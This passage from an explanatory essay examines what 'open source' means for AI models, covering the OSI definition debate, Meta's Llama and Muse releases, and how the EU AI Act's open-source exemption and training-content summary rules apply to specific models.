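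The OSI reasonably answers that outsiders should have the same ability to change a system as its original developers. Meta can remove a dataset, correct a faulty filter and train Llama again. Users who have only the weights can add training on top of what Meta did, but they would need the code and information about the data to change how the model was made. The volunteers who advised the OSI also judged the code for training and data processing more important for modification than the data.

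Weights also let people shrink a model to fit cheaper hardware and examine its internal calculations. But people need the training data to check what went into the model. Besides leaked test questions, they might look for a particular author's books or someone's medical details, or try to find out whether a strange answer came from a few bad documents or from the instruction tuning. Researchers can sometimes get a model to reproduce passages it memorized, which is strong evidence that those passages were in the training data, but failing to extract a passage doesn't show it was absent. With the data, they can search for the passage, which takes far less computing than retraining the model.

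### The opposite complaint: too lax about data

Other critics think the OSI's definition requires too little, because a model can qualify as open source even if its developer withholds the training data. They include Bruce Perens, who drafted the original Open Source Definition, and Amanda Brock, chief executive of the advocacy group OpenUK.

According to slides from the OSPO Alliance, the Free Software Foundation would call an application nonfree if its makers withheld personal medical data, but thinks that using it "could be ethically excusable". The OSI, by contrast, lets a good reason for withholding data count toward meeting its definition. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy doesn't yet know whether respecting users' rights requires public training sets, and he expects a reasonable answer to take at least a decade.

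The OSI replies that a strict rule on training data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data, while proprietary developers could still train on everything else. It says this might leave no open source medical AI. It also compares its data information requirement to the older rule for software, which makes exact rebuilds of a program possible but doesn't require anyone to guarantee them. Groups that want more, it says, can add requirements.

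This seems a good argument for having a category of well-documented models with private data, but a weaker one for calling them open source, since the size of a category doesn't determine what belongs in it. The Open Source Initiative itself says that open data is the best way to let users study a system. Outsiders also have to trust a description of hidden data because they can't compare it with the data, so if a hospital described its patient records carelessly, nobody outside would notice.

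Before version 1.0, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse raised a different concern, that any yes-or-no definition gives companies a single target for lobbying, because moving the threshold changes the result for every model near it. Phrases such as "sufficiently detailed" are obvious targets. Davies reports that the OSI consulted representatives of Meta, Microsoft and Google, among others. But if Meta pushed for a definition that Llama could meet, it failed, so version 1.0 is a weak example of this danger. The danger may be greater in a revision, when companies know exactly which requirement excludes them.

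### Where things stand in late 2026

Version 1.0 is still the OSI's standard, but the organization has been holding salons to discuss how to revise it. Critics want opposite changes on data, so a revision that satisfies both sides seems unlikely.

Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, deliberately names no correct level of openness. Its *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, published in August 2026, presents a framework that grew out of a 2024 meeting of more than 40 researchers, developers and policy experts. Like Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, it treats openness as a gradient across separate components. It also holds that safety depends on the whole system around a model, including moderation and the setting in which people use it. The framework is useful for describing a release, but it gives little help in deciding whether "open source" is a false description, and a company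 could cite the gradient to defend almost any use of the word "open".

Companies have become more careful with their wording, though not consistently. In 2024, Davies reported Maffulli's statement that Google and Microsoft had stopped using "open source" for models that weren't fully open, but that talks with Meta had gone nowhere. Meta has since changed its practice too, and its October 2026 announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, uses the accurate term in its title. Meta says there that the license has "limited commercial terms" and lets "many developers" use the model for free, which gives readers fair notice that some can't. Muse Spark Open wouldn't meet the OSI's definition, but Meta doesn't claim in the announcement that it does, so the charge of open-washing has little basis.

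The looser usage persists in speech. That same day Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company would "generally not open-source our most powerful models" (quoted in Constantin (2026), *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*). This implies that releasing a weaker model's weights counts as open-sourcing it.

Muse Glimmer is a harder case than Llama because its license is unobjectionable. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) called it open source in the headline, as did The Philadelphia Inquirer. But according to Saini's *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (2026), Brock told a reporter that Glimmer has a true open source license with no commercial restrictions but isn't fully open source, because Meta released only the weights and not the training data, code and other components. Glimmer also falls short of the OSI's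 definition. Most of the people calling it open source were outside Meta, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for any open-washing.

OpenAI described GPT OSS as open-weight when it released the model in 2025, although "OSS" usually stands for open-source software. Mistral has used both "open-weight" and "open source", sometimes for the same release. Among Chinese developers, Alibaba still favors "open source". Constantin reports that in October 2026 Alibaba's chairman told an audience in Turin that open source was Europe's only route to independence. A buyer who follows that advice still has to check each model's license and data.

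## Testing for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption

In the EU, whether a model counts as open source also affects what its developer has to document. Working from a February 2024 draft, before the AI Act was final, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warned that a developer could avoid giving a detailed account of its training data and fine-tuning by releasing the model under an open license. They expected this to make open source status very attractive to companies. Developers of open models would still have to publish a summary of training content, and Liesenfeld and Dingemanse expected lobbyists to concentrate on the template for it. They wrote that deciding what counts as "sufficiently detailed" would "literally become a million dollar question".

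This was a forecast about incentives, since the Act was not yet in force and no company could have used the exemption. The paper also somewhat overstated the exemption's benefit. It says open providers would supply the summary "instead" of full documentation, but Algolia's *Article 52c*, a copy of the draft provision, requires the summary from every provider. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also counted conformity assessments and human oversight among the duties of general-purpose providers, but neither is on the list of those duties in the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

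### What the exemption covers

The adopted rules are in Articles 53 and 54. They apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, the companies that put such models on the EU market under their own name. As a rough guide, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers have five basic duties. The table is based on *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*, a guide to the rules by the law firm Slaughter and May.

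| Duty | Qualifying open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators, on request | Excused | Owed |
| Documentation for companies that build the model into their products | Excused | Owed |
| A representative in the EU (for providers from elsewhere) | Excused | Owed |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Owed | Owed |
| A public training-content summary | Owed | Owed |

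The Act classifies the most capable models as posing systemic risk. Their providers must also evaluate them for dangers, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

The summary is the only document in the table that a provider must publish, so a company that wrongly relied on the exemption would not be withholding anything it had to make public. It would disadvantage regulators, who would have no ready account of the training process to request, and the companies building on the model.

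The Act's preamble justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models help research and innovation, and that they already "ensure high levels of transparency" if their weights, architecture and usage information are public. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse dispute the claim about transparency in their audit. The European Commission partly agrees with them, writing in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that an open release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information on the data used for training", which is why the copyright policy and the summary remain compulsory.

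### The test, in order

The guidelines date from July 2025. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. A provider that wants the exemption has to get through six questions:

1. Does the model pose systemic risk? The Act presumes that it does above 10^25 training operations, and the Commission can designate models below that line. A model in this class gets no exemption, whatever its license.
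2. Does the license let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model? All four rights are necessary.
3. Does the license contain a disqualifying restriction? The Commission's examples are limits to noncommercial or research use, bans on redistribution, thresholds based on the number of users, and separate commercial licenses for particular uses.
4. Are any other limits on use really safety terms? They must address a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, be proportionate to it, and not unfairly target particular groups.
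5. Does the provider make money from access? Letting academics in free while charging businesses counts, and so does offering the model only on a website that charges or shows advertising. Demanding personal data counts too, unless the provider needs it purely for security. Optional paid support is fine.
6. Are the weights, the architecture and the usage information public? The last of these covers at least the model's inputs, outputs, capabilities and limitations, and what a company needs to build it into a product.

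None of the six questions is about training data or training code, so on those points the test is much easier to pass than the Open Source AI Definition, which also doesn't allow safety restrictions. The EU's test is stricter mainly about making money, since open-source licenses normally allow people to sell copies.

### Five cases

A smaller Llama model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, fails on its license. To see which class it belongs to, the Commission's guidelines offer a formula for estimating training compute:

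C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens (units of text). Meta trained the 8-billion-weight model on over 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 7 × 10^23 operations. That is enough for a general-purpose model but far below the threshold for systemic risk. However, the license contains Meta's 700-million-user threshold, and user thresholds are on the Commission's list of disqualifying restrictions. This one disqualifies the model even though it affects only a handful of companies.

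Llama 4 has an additional problem because Meta excludes EU developers from its license for multimodal models, and all the released Llama 4 models are multimodal. The European Commission allows a provider to verify who is downloading a model, but not to discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. A license that gives EU developers no rights can hardly satisfy the requirement that anyone interested may obtain the model. Meta might reply that it isn't offering Llama 4 in the EU and so has no duties there to be exempted from. That argument would work only if Meta also kept the model out of its own European products, because the Commission counts building a model into an app as placing the model on the market.

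Llama 3.1 405B fails at the first question. Meta reported training it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same figure Meta published. This is almost four times the threshold, so the model would still be far above it even with the 30% error that the Commission tolerates in such estimates. Meta could still try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model's capabilities don't match those of the most advanced models. That argument gets stronger every month for a model from July 2024. But even if Meta succeeded, the model wouldn't qualify for the exemption, because its license has the same user threshold as the small one's.

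Muse Glimmer can probably qualify even though Meta withheld the training data and code. Its Apache 2.0 license grants all four rights and costs nothing. By the formula, a model with 30 billion weights would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations. That is a lot for a model this size, though later training and privately generated synthetic data also count toward the total. If Glimmer took less than 10^25 operations and Meta has published enough about its architecture and use, Meta doesn't have to give regulators or product builders any documentation for it.

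It is hard to tell whether a model under a Responsible AI License qualifies for the exemption. The European Commission says in its guidelines that a license should allow use "without any restrictions" except those about attribution and passing the model on under comparable terms, but elsewhere in them it accepts the safety terms described in question 4. Those terms are presumably an exception to the general rule, in which case a ban on using the model to plan attacks would easily pass. BloomZ's rule about disclosing machine-generated text is less clear, since it applies to harmless product descriptions as well as political propaganda. A lawyer could defend the rule as protection against deception or attack it as disproportionate. The Commission doesn't explain whether one excessive term would disqualify an otherwise acceptable license, so a cautious provider would prepare the documentation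 anyway.

People who adapt one of these models rarely need to ask whether the exemption covers them, because the guidelines treat them as providers only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If they do become providers, their documentation and summary have to cover only what they changed.

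### How much does the training-content summary reveal?

The exemption doesn't remove the duty to publish a summary of training content, so the summary's level of detail largely determines what outsiders learn about a weights-only release. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published in July 2025, describes the template as a "common minimal baseline".

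According to the trade news site PYMNTS, a provider's summary must identify the model and its versions, give the types and size of the training data, and list the public and private datasets used, including private datasets licensed directly or obtained through intermediaries. For scraped material, it must name the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of data collected. Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training* adds that licensed data need less detail, and that the provider must publish the summary on its website and wherever it distributes the model, no later than the launch.

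This is more than Meta ever published about Llama 2's data, but much less than the data itself or even the OSI's data information. Nobody could use it to rebuild a model or search it for a leaked test question. The policy group Open Future complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) accepted broad ranges where the group's own blueprint had asked for precise dataset sizes. The weaker text is consistent with Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's prediction that companies would lobby over the template, but it doesn't prove that lobbying weakened it. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, the AI Office can check whether a provider filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether a particular work was in the training data.

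Compliance started slowly. In March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published any summaries, as Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, keeps a tracker, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, and by December 2026 it had found 80 summaries, including some from all three companies. It listed another 46 models that seemed to need one and had none. AIAL grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness, with a method that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, set out. Open-weight models appear across almost the whole range:

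| Open-weight model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemma 4 | Google | C+ | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| GPT OSS | OpenAI | None found | None found |

Muse Glimmer has the same grades as Claude Opus 5, a closed model from Anthropic. Releasing the weights evidently doesn't make a company more forthcoming about its data. Apertus, which published its data anyway, does far better. The grades are the judgments of one group, AIAL, which openly campaigns for fuller disclosure, but its specific complaints are easy to check. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for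 them. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so readers couldn't tell which pages were used. Some summaries were also very hard to find. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from the model's documentation.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, order changes or a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

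The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, had found the regulator very cooperative until then. That week, Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. The recipients included developers that had not published a training-content summary, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name them. A company that ignores a request gets a second one and then risks a fine. Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

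Providers that placed a model on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The later deadline applies to every Llama model up to Llama 4, which probably explains why none of them is on AIAL's list of missing summaries. Providers don't have to retrain these older models, and if they can no longer reconstruct what was in the training data, they may say so in the summary and justify the gap. GPT OSS came out three days after the August 2025 cutoff, so OpenAI gets no grace period for it.

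Outsiders can't easily tell which providers are using the exemption. The guidelines describe no application process, so a provider decides for itself that it qualifies and doesn't prepare the documents. Those documents aren't public anyway, so an exempt company looks the same as one that has complied without announcing it. The copyright requests don't help identify exempt providers either, because they concern duties that open-source providers also have. The public would learn of a refusal only if the Commission challenged a provider's assessment and one side disclosed the dispute.

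### How the forecast turned out

The Commission's reading of the license requirement is close to what critics of open-washing wanted. A company can't get the exemption just by calling its model open source, and restrictions like those Meta, Stability AI and Mistral placed on commercial users disqualify a model. Llama was the 2024 paper's prime example of open-washing, but on this reading Meta gets no legal privilege from calling it open source. For Llama, that leaves only reputation and users as the benefits in the objection's first premise.

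Liesenfeld and Dingemanse were more accurate about data. If a model is below the systemic-risk threshold, a company can release the weights under an approved license, withhold the training data and still qualify for the exemption, as Meta probably does with Muse Glimmer. The training-data summary is the only public check on what such a model was trained on, and most of the large companies fill it in poorly.

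The paper's claim about incentives looks weaker. Mistral released its 7B model under Apache 2.0 without disclosing the training data in September 2023, months before the draft the paper discusses, so companies clearly had other reasons to release models this way. The exemption is worth little to a company like Meta or Google, which has to write the same kinds of documents anyway for its closed models and its most capable ones. It probably matters more to a small developer outside the EU, which avoids the paperwork and the cost of a representative.
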